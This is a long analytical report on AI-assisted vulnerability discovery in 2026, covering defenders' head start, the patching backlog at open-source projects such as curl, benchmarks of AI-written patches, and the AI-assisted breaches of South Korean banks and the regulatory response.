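Now suppose repair is slow. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%, although many of the reports were only weeks old. At that rate (f = 0.14), defenders remove fewer than one of the attackers' ten flaws, so their better model makes very little difference.

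If attackers get the same tool and defenders still fix everything they find (a = 0.6, f = 1), 24 flaws remain usable, six times as many as when only defenders had it.

The formula also shows when equally good tools would help defenders. If both sides find the same share p, and defenders fix everything they find, the number of usable flaws is N × p × (1 − p). This gives nine usable flaws when p is 10%, a peak of 25 at 50%, nine again at 90%, and about five at 95%. Better tools for everyone therefore increase the number of usable flaws at first, and bring it below the starting level only when both sides find more than 90% of flaws. Mozilla's hope of finding all the defects corresponds to p near 100%. The improvement also depends on repairs. If p is 95% but defenders fix only 14% of what they find (f = 0.14), about 82 flaws remain usable.

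### When both sides find the same flaws

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that defenders are no more likely to find a flaw that attackers find than any other flaw. This would be roughly true if each side picked flaws at random, but some flaws are easier to find than others.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that an AI system from the security company AISLE had found earlier. They told each model which files to examine and gave it four attempts. When the models first prepared a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 others. If the models had succeeded independently of one another at their individual rates, fewer than one flaw would be expected in either group. Most of the flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that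 none found were in C, the language used for much of the older infrastructure software.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) also found a large overlap, with 227 of 265 confirmed security flaws each found by at least two models. There are signs of overlap outside tests too. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

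The opposite extreme from independence is that attackers find only flaws that defenders have also found. The number of usable flaws is then N × a × (1 − f). The table compares the two assumptions for 100 flaws, of which defenders find 60.

| Situation | Usable flaws if the searches are independent | Usable flaws if they overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find 10, defenders fix all their finds | 4 | 0 |
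| Attackers find 10, defenders fix 14% | 9 | 9 |
| Attackers find 60, defenders fix all their finds | 24 | 0 |
| Attackers find 60, defenders fix 14% | 55 | 52 |

A head start is much more valuable when attackers and defenders find the same flaws, provided defenders use the time to fix them. Attackers who later get the same model would search the same code and find nothing usable. If repair is slow, this overlap hardly changes the total number of usable flaws, but it makes each unfixed flaw more dangerous. Attackers who find 60% of flaws independently of defenders would miss 40% of those waiting for a patch, whereas with complete overlap they would miss none. Project Zero gave a similar reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines.

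In practice, the flaws that defenders and attackers find overlap only partly. The best model in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* found 160 of the 265 flaws after two runs. A defender who uses only one model will therefore leave some flaws for an attacker who uses a different one. In *HoF-Bench*, one attempt by each of four leading models found about 68 flaws on average, slightly more than the 65 from four attempts by the best model.

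### What the view depends on

A head start helps only while attackers lack a comparable tool. Early evidence suggested that Glasswing partners had that head start. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws associated with Mythos. With three attempts at each flaw, GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), found none. The sample is small, but the real gap was probably wider than this result suggests because, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) explains, a model pointed to the right part of a program has a much easier task than one that must search all of it.

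On at least one measure, ExploitBench, Anthropic's lead over other developers lasted less than five months, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed Mythos Preview by 1 September. Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's model, has also been available to the public since June. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocks some high-risk security requests and passes them to a weaker model. Defenders' head start with these models now depends on safeguards rather than secrecy.

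Open-weight models have no such protection, and one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. But open-weight models may be further behind at finding flaws. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best commercial model found 116 distinct bugs, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. Defenders may therefore keep some lead, but AI developers would have to renew it with each new generation of models.

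The case for giving defenders the strongest models first also depends on fast repair. Anthropic agrees that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, and many Glasswing partners also use the model to write patches. When Cloudflare tried this, a few of the patches fixed the original bug but broke something else the code relied on, so people still have to test them.

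Finally, the argument depends on defenders being able to reduce the number of undiscovered flaws by finding and fixing them. Firefox is the best documented example so far. Mozilla said in the spring that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found at least 81 more of high severity. That is fewer than the 180 high-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found, as one would expect if fewer remained. But the two models differed, and the effort behind each search may have too, so the comparison cannot show whether the number of remaining flaws is shrinking.

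### New code and new flaws

Critics of the head-start argument can accept that defenders remove old flaws and still doubt that the flaws will ever run out. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the number of flaws is finite "for any fixed system", but developers change most software continually. The paper also cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce more products to defend, and more complex ones. Mozilla concedes that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws may grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

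*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue in which new flaws keep arriving and stay open to attack until someone finds and patches them. Security then depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up attacks and patching, but discovery cannot keep pace, and the expected number of exploits grows without limit. This supports giving defenders better tools for discovery, although they would have to keep searching indefinitely.

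Anthropic and Mozilla reply that defenders can check new code before it ships. Some Glasswing partners already do this with Mythos Preview, and Mozilla planned to scan each change as developers add it to Firefox. Models can also help rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which rule out some common kinds of flaw. A company that keeps its source code private has a particular advantage before release, because outsiders have nothing to search.

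Checking would have to be good enough to offset any growth in code. Suppose AI doubles the amount of code a company writes, with as many flaws per line as before. Catching half of the new flaws would only keep the number reaching users at its old level, while catching 60% would reduce it by a fifth. Current models will miss some flaws that later models can find, so the company would have to search its released code again whenever a stronger model appears.

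This reply applies to software that somebody still maintains. It offers little to a water utility whose pump controllers stopped receiving patches years ago.

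## The case that repair, not discovery, is the limit

Open-source projects depend on maintainers, who review, correct and release the code. Many maintainers accept that AI models find real flaws, but they argue that finding more helps little if nobody has time to check and fix the ones already reported.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) recalls that when he led the security team for the Go programming language, he taught new colleagues that they owed every security report a prompt answer, because the finder was giving them knowledge they could not easily get elsewhere. Now, he writes, anyone can get similar findings from a model, and the bottleneck is "assessing which ones are real", which outsiders can do little about unless the maintainers already trust them. A maintainer of Netty, a widely used networking library, says the hard part is now the fix, which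 depends entirely on maintainers' limited time (quoted in 商傳媒, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, 2026).

The best documented case is curl, a data-transfer program and library with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Many of the earlier AI-written reports described flaws that did not exist, and curl stopped paying bug bounties in February 2026. By the spring, reports of nonexistent flaws had almost disappeared. Stenberg calls the new problem "high volume, high quality" and considers it much harder, because his team can't in good conscience ignore a report that is probably right.

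Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed Stenberg's account, according to etn.se's *New problem*. heise's *Comment* reports that the developers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, have also appealed for support. Maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey, according to Zorz (2026), *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

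### Anthropic's open-source scan

Anthropic's scan of open-source software gives the most detailed figures on how many findings lead to a patch. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 projects, listed 23,019 candidate flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what happened to those 6,202, then gives the latest totals for flaws of every severity, which also include findings by other Claude models.

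| Stage | 22 May, high and critical | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

In May, Anthropic estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 candidates they assessed, or 62.4%, and applying that rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical gives about 3,870. The estimate assumes that reviewers would confirm the remaining candidates at the same rate. It also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, some of which may prove more serious.

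The figures in each column are not strict subsets of the ones above them, so a percentage calculated from one row to the next is only a rough guide. Some maintainers asked to receive findings without outside review, and Anthropic had sent them 1,129 by 22 May. The 530 serious flaws reported include 175 of these, whose only severity rating was the model's own. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. The 530 and the 827 add up to 1,357, which is more than the 1,094 confirmed.

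Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Anthropic had reported at least 1,484 flaws by 22 May (1,129 unreviewed findings and 355 other serious ones), and the 90-day period had ended for all of them by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for these flaws, maintainers would have patched only 42% of them. The true share could be higher if Anthropic has missed some patches or if many of the early reports were duplicates. Up to 2019, software makers fixed 97% of Project Zero's reports in time, but Project Zero reported far fewer flaws, many of them in large companies' products.

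A more critical analysis by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Anthropic's own count of fixed flaws is 629. VulnCheck's may be lower because the ledger shows little about a flaw until its disclosure period ends. On either count, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

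The size of the backlog doesn't measure its danger. Stenberg says that every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years has been low or medium severity, and that the latest high-severity one dates from October 2023. But curl is unusually well tested, and reviewers of Anthropic's scan confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws in other projects.

### Where the time goes

A maintainer who receives a report first has to read it and reproduce the flaw in the right version of the program with realistic settings. Reports from models often include a working demonstration, which makes part of this work easier, but they also run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a set of image-processing tools, told the GitHub and Microsoft researchers whose trial 商傳媒 covered that reading and understanding one report took 30 minutes to an hour. Christopher Robinson, technology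 chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, gave a higher figure of two to eight unpaid hours per report in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and said some now get hundreds at once.

The maintainer then has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability and, if so, how serious it is. This requires knowing the software's documented behaviour and how people use it. When someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for the project in May, the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent hours on them and concluded that three were documented behaviour, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Severity ratings also need checking. Of the 1,587 real flaws in Anthropic's May figures, reviewers rated 493 as less serious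 than the model had.

Duplicates take up more time as more people run similar tools on the same code. Anthropic has marked about 1,654 of its own findings as duplicates, according to VulnCheck. Its published total of reports fell between October and November because it found so many duplicates among the flaws it had already reported, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the scan's reviewed findings as real, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

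The next step is the fix, which must remove the flaw without breaking programs that rely on the code. In slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that assessing an issue takes hours to days, but fixing it is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Other projects seem to find fixing flaws harder. Some maintainers told Anthropic that they needed more time to design patches, and serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that have patches, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

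Finally, the project has to release the fix. For curl, this includes working out which old versions contain the flaw, writing an advisory for users and answering the person who reported it. A fix in the project's code does not reach most users until it is part of a release.

Finding flaws costs very little compared with this work. Stenberg's slides cite an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in staff time, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any repairs.

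### Why some maintainers asked for slower reporting

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting so that they had time to design patches. Faster reporting can leave users worse off. Suppose a project receives one valid report a day and can fix one flaw every three days, in order of arrival. On day 135 it fixes the flaw reported on day 45, just as the 90-day disclosure period for that flaw ends. Every flaw reported after day 45 becomes public before the project fixes it. With a 30-day deadline, like the one Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from January 2027, the same happens to every flaw reported after day 15.

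If the finder waits to report flaws, fewer deadlines expire, but an attacker may find the same flaws before the maintainer knows about them. Valsorda thinks attackers probably have the same trouble telling real findings from false ones, which would slow them down too. But an attacker needs only a few good findings and can discard the rest, while the maintainer has to deal with all of them.

In July 2026 curl went further and accepted no vulnerability reports for a month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. No emergency required the project to assign a CVE. Several other projects also took breaks. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had. One quiet month is weak evidence that a pause is safe,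 particularly for a project with fewer paid developers or more serious flaws.

### Where repair is faster

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the work. A company can assign its own staff, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many these customers had found, so the share they fixed is unknown. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

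Open-source projects can also fix a large share of the flaws reported to them when the reports are few and well prepared. Microsoft researchers used an AI system to find flaws in the Linux kernel and sent its developers 59 reports. The developers had accepted 38 fixes when *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) was written.

GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, and its parent company Microsoft tested this approach on six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports. GitHub's staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a specific fix, taking about two days on each project. By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in a released version.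 The share of flaws fixed is more than four times that in Anthropic's scan. But the trial was small, and all six projects had already received support from a GitHub fund, so other projects may not do as well.

These results narrow the maintainers' claim. Repair limits security most where a few people maintain code without the staff to fix it, and less where companies pay people to do the work. Critical sectors use both kinds of software, often in the same product. A bank can fix the payment application it wrote, but has to wait for others to fix the open-source libraries inside it.

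### How good AI-written patches are

If models could also write reliable patches, maintainers would have less to do. Models have become good at stopping a reported crash, but they are much less reliable at removing its cause without changing the program's other behavior.

The 2025 AIxCC finals provided early evidence that automatic checks can miss faulty patches. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, manually inspected patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 of 53 by Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of 57 by another patching system. Some fixed the wrong cause. One stopped a crash in video software but produced incorrect colours at the edges of the picture. Most of the complete systems in the contest did better, and the more accurate ones tested their patches against several attacks or large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

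Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested three generations of Claude models on 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. After each patch, they rebuilt the program, ran the crashing input ten times and ran the project's existing tests. They then added the test the project's developers had written for their own fix. In one example, a function in the programming language PHP crashed when given a number and an array (a list of values). A patch that makes the function reject mixed inputs stops the crash and passes the old tests, but fails the developers' test because the function is meant to accept some mixtures, such as a number and a piece of text.

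*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs. It used flaws whose cause was not at the point where the program crashed, and altered the code so that a model could not simply repeat a published fix from memory. On an older test, about a quarter of AI patches closely resembled the developers' own. A patch counted as correct only if it stopped many variants of the attack, gave the same results as a reference fix on harmless inputs, and passed the project's tests.

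| Test and model | Stops the original crash | Passes the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| 112 real bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| 112 real bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| 112 real bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| 213 harder tasks, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| 213 harder tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |

Both studies show clear progress from the models of 2025 to those of 2026, but both also show that stopping the crash is poor evidence that a patch is good. About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' test. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget for their best system from $5 to $25 a task, its success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 systems solved.

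Existing tests miss many regressions, where something that worked before a patch no longer does. Opus 4.7's patches passed the projects' old tests 94.6% of the time, even though many failed the new test. In *PatchBench*, 95.7% of patches on average introduced no new memory errors on harmless inputs, but only 75.5% kept the program's output correct. In software that calculates a drug dose or controls a valve, a wrong output can be worse than a crash because it may go unnoticed.

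These results probably understate what AI can do for ordinary repairs. The *PatchBench* tasks were deliberately hard, and developers' tests can reject an acceptable patch that uses a different design. The newest models in the two studies were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, so GPT-6 Astra and its successors may do better. But even a perfect patch saves curl only the work of writing the fix, which Stenberg says is usually quick. Its maintainers still have to decide whether the flaw is real and whether the change suits the software. Stenberg says AI reviewers often catch problems that human reviewers missed, but are not yet good enough to replace them.

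### Funding and help with triage

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives maintainers money, training and access to experts. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) credits the fund with faster fixes in 67 projects that AI software depends on. Because the projects received all three together, the result doesn't show how much money alone would achieve. The six-project trial gives a better idea of what help with triage can do because it recorded both the checking and the fixes that followed, but it had no comparison group.

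Anthropic now also offers a faster and less labour-intensive service, the free OSS Scanner, which sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The reports include proposed fixes, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). Maintainers no longer have to wait for an outside firm, but they have to do its work themselves. VulnCheck found that curl had judged that 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still have described ordinary bugs worth fixing, but the curl team had to assess all 34 to find out.

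Stenberg would like the companies that use curl to pay for more developers. The project belongs to no company or umbrella organisation, and support contracts pay for some of its developers to work on it full time. Curl kept supporting its paying customers during the July pause, which gave worried companies a reason to sign a contract, but Stenberg says none did.

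## The case that ordinary security weaknesses matter most

Adam Meyers, who leads the team that tracks attackers at the security firm CrowdStrike, puts more weight on weaknesses that defenders already know how to prevent, such as missing patches, untested websites and neglected systems. The arguments for giving defenders a head start and for faster repair focus instead on flaws that somebody has yet to find or fix. Meyers says AI has made attacks faster and more numerous, but that they use techniques security firms have seen before, as 방 (2026) reports in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"*. If he is right, an organisation that applied familiar controls to everything it runs would stop much of what AI-driven attackers attempt.

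Official advice in Britain rests on a similar idea. The government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that apply five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. CrowdStrike has an interest in the argument because it sells products that provide some of these controls, but regulators, which have no such interest, have made it too. South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) said in March that a significant share of incidents at financial firms came from ignoring basic security rather than from advanced hacking, according to Herald Business' *FSS holds virtual meeting with 491 electronic finance firms*. Meyers's main example was a series of break-ins at South Korean banks that autumn.

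### The South Korean bank breaches

The first breach came to light on 30 September 2026. Within a week, Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank, BNK Busan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank had reported leaks of customer data. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank had detected attempts but confirmed no leak (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). Shinhan said the attack exposed the names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. Yegaram's breach affected about 40,000 people, and Hana's affected 89. KB Kookmin first reported 119 affected customers and later raised the figure to 2,210.

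On 7 October CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described the attacker's servers and tools. The main one was ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program that a Chinese security engineer had published that year. ARTEX connects to a separate AI model, and its page says not to use it against real online systems, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). The attacker ran it mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model.

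The attacker had also left folders on these servers open to anyone. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings, instructions in Chinese for penetration testing, and records of sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, and in some sessions the attacker used Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, which is from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. The session records therefore do not show that Anthropic's models carried out the intrusions, although CrowdStrike says the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

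In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked Meyers what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do, and Meyers replied, "All of it." The tools found weaknesses in websites and carried out SQL injection, an old type of attack that abuses the way a website passes requests to its database. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, likewise said AI now lets people hack "without specialized skills".

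The attacker's identity is much less certain. In one session the user asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, and CrowdStrike thinks the details were probably the attacker's own. But according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), the user had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. Police had not ruled out an organised group, and found that the attacker had used most of the 28 internet addresses identified so far to hide their traces. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, which Meyers says means more than 50% likely.

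At one bank the attacker broke into a service that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications, and at another into a system that supports employees' mobile work. None of the known entry points was a core banking system. Meyers argues that banks that tested only their central systems had left their other systems exposed: "there was no security and poor hygiene on those systems".

### Which breaches belong to this attacker

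The number of known victims kept rising after CrowdStrike's report. On 14 October the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the main financial regulator, counted 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). The firms included four banks, as well as savings banks, lenders, a payment provider, cryptocurrency businesses and a federation of credit cooperatives. By 5 November the FSC had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms, with more than 470,000 records exposed and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen (The Korea Times, *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms*, 2026). The stolen money belonged to smaller brokerages, insurers and online financial businesses, not their customers.

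Accounts conflict on what data was exposed. In October the regulator said the data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers but, as far as it knew, no account or card numbers. According to the November report, the regulator said the leaks did not include names or national identification numbers. The October description is more plausible because Shinhan had already told customers that the attacker obtained their names.

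The evidence tying breaches to the ARTEX user is strongest for Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the targets in the recovered records overlap with the victims named in earlier reports. Coker also lists Yegaram among the campaign's reported victims. For the wider group of 16, the regulator was still investigating whether one attacker was responsible and whether the hacking had involved AI, according to 도's *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (2026). The evidence therefore does not show that all 37 breached firms were victims of one novice with an AI tool.

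On 7 December, 김 (2026) reported in *산업은행 해킹 피해 공식 확인···개인신용정보 13개 항목 유출* that the state-run Korea Development Bank had confirmed a leak of personal credit information. This brought the number of banks with confirmed leaks since late September to at least eight. 김 does not connect the new leak to the ARTEX campaign, which CrowdStrike dates to late September and early October.

### What regulators and banks did next

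Before the attacks, on 9 September, the FSS called in financial firms' security chiefs and told them to prepare for hacking with models as capable as Mythos, according to Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026). Banks had been deploying AI security tools since at least July, according to The Korea Times' *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* (2026).

After the first breaches, regulators checked 555 firms on 12 security items and found that 130 (23.4%) fell short. Common failings were missing security updates, poor control of systems that their makers no longer supported, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak checks on who could use external systems and what they could do there. These findings fit Meyers's argument but do not prove that the attacker used any particular failing. The problems were also most widespread among electronic payment firms and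 online lenders, whereas the first victims included some of the country's largest banks. However, a bank can do well on a general checklist and still run one neglected service.

Regulators therefore want financial firms to list all their computer systems, rank them by importance and name someone responsible for each, according to *대형 금융사 보안 취약점 점검 연 2회로…IT자산 관리 의무화* (이, 2026). Large firms will have to check for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once, and the checks must cover every system connected, even indirectly, to their electronic finance systems. The rules are due to take effect in the first quarter of 2027. Even twice a year is slow compared with AI-driven attacks. If a bank opens a new service the day after a check, the service may go untested for six months, although an attacker could find a flaw in it within hours.

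The FSS also supports a bill that would allow fines of up to 3% of revenue when neglect of basic controls leads to a breach, as 성 (2026) reports in *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진*. Regulators are considering a shared monitoring service for smaller firms. However, oversight also creates risks, because the information firms submit about their own security could help an attacker choose the next target. In November an attacker broke into the website that the Financial Security Institute uses to assess firms' defences and may have obtained such information, according to The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026).

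The large banks responded mainly by raising their cybersecurity budgets. The figures in the table come from Lee (2026), *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree*.

| Bank | 2026 security budget (billion won) | Planned for 2027 (billion won) | Security specialists as a share of IT staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | 40.6 | 115 | 6% |
| Hana | 31.8 | 100.1 | not given |
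| Woori | 61.6 | 76.3 | 5.6% |
| KB Kookmin | 86.1 | over 100 (not final) | 1% |

KB Kookmin had the largest budget of the four banks in 2026, but expected to spend only 60% of it and had 17 security specialists among 1,673 IT employees. Its head of security held five posts at once. Woori, the only bank without a confirmed leak, expected to spend 87% of its budget and was the only one to report that its head of security had blocked or delayed a decision in the past three years. Four banks are too few to show that these differences explain why Woori had no confirmed leak, but KB Kookmin's figures suggest that a lack of money was not its main problem.

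### Why AI makes neglect costlier

Many neglected systems used to escape attack because they were not worth an expert's time. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain that studying the software, then writing and testing an exploit, takes about as much work for one victim as for a million. Skilled attackers therefore concentrated on widely used software or a few rich targets. They mostly ignored what the paper calls the long tail, the many small, old or custom-built systems that each have few users.

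A simple calculation shows what happens when the fixed cost falls. If an exploit costs F to develop and each victim is worth v to the attacker, the attacker breaks even at:

Victims needed = F ÷ v

Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 and each victim brings in $1,000. The attacker needs 50 victims to break even, so someone attacking for profit has no reason to target a program that only ten small companies use. If the exploit costs $200, the attacker makes an $800 profit from the first victim. The other figures are illustrative, but $200 is realistic for some attacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost less than that.

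Most attempts fail, and each one costs something. If an attempt succeeds with probability s and costs c, the number of targets an attacker has to try before breaking even, on average, is:

Targets needed = F ÷ (s × v − c)

If 1% of attempts succeed and each costs $5, an attempt earns $10 on average, or $5 after costs. To break even, the attacker has to try 10,000 targets if the exploit costs $50,000, but only 40 if it costs $200. Zhuo and colleagues therefore think AI agents can be dangerous without being expert hackers.

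In the formula, basic controls help by lowering the success rate. If it falls to 0.4%, an attempt earns $4 on average but costs $5, so the attacker loses money however cheap the exploit was. But if AI also cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, the attack becomes profitable again after about 67 targets. Defenders would have to keep improving as attempts get cheaper. An attacker who wants to cause disruption, as a hostile state might, may not care about profit.

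In the South Korean attacks, AI probably helped more by reducing the labour and skill required than by developing exploits, since SQL injection was already easy for someone who knew how to do it. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. The same tools are available to others. CrowdStrike was tracking at least six attackers who use AI agents, and said it had found twice as many in the latest three months as in the previous three.

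Unlike Meyers, Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI agents that can attack, in order to predict what criminals will do. They reason that refusals and other safeguards in AI models cannot stop attackers who run open-weight models. They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained to find flaws in real software, and rules that confine attacking agents to audited cyber ranges, with the lessons passed on to agents that can only defend.

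The two positions are compatible in practice. If an attacker has the resources to examine a bank's loan-broker service with an AI agent, so does the bank, which could use the same kind of agent to test systems its human testers never had time for. The bank still has to know that those systems exist and have someone who can fix them.

### The controls and what they could have stopped

The table lists the main controls that follow from this argument. Its last column is inferred from the known entry points and the failings regulators found across the sector.

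| Control | What it involves | Likely effect in the South Korean attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full inventory | Listing every system and who is responsible for it | Would have shown that the broker and staff systems needed the same care as core systems |
| Testing everything exposed | Looking for common mistakes in every system that outsiders can reach | Would probably have found the SQL injection weaknesses first |
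| Patching and retirement | Installing updates and replacing software that no longer gets them | Would have removed known flaws, though it is unclear whether the attacker used any |
| Access checks | Confirming who a user is and what they may see | Would have blocked outsiders, unless a flaw let them bypass the checks |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Having people or software respond to unusual activity at any hour | Could have cut the theft short |
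| Separation and least privilege | Keeping networks apart, and giving each person and program only the access they need | Would have reduced the number of records within reach |

SQL injection, for example, is an ordinary weakness that a supplier's patch usually cannot fix in a service that a bank wrote for itself. The mistake is in the bank's own code, so the bank's programmers have to find and correct it. Testing therefore matters at least as much as prompt patching for services like these.

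Monitoring might have been unusually effective. Meyers says that attackers who use AI agents move quickly and issue many commands, but that endpoint detection can still track them. Endpoint detection helps only on machines where it is installed, and a system missing from the inventory is likely to be unmonitored.

### Unknown flaws in well-kept systems

Good hygiene does not remove a flaw that nobody knows about. A hospital that has installed every patch and replaced every obsolete computer it can may still run a program with a zero-day in it. In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues wrote that AI agents might not routinely discover new zero-days, but by September GPT-6 Astra was finding and exploiting them in OpenAI's and Irregular's tests. If organisations fix their ordinary weaknesses, attackers will also have more reason to look for unknown ones.

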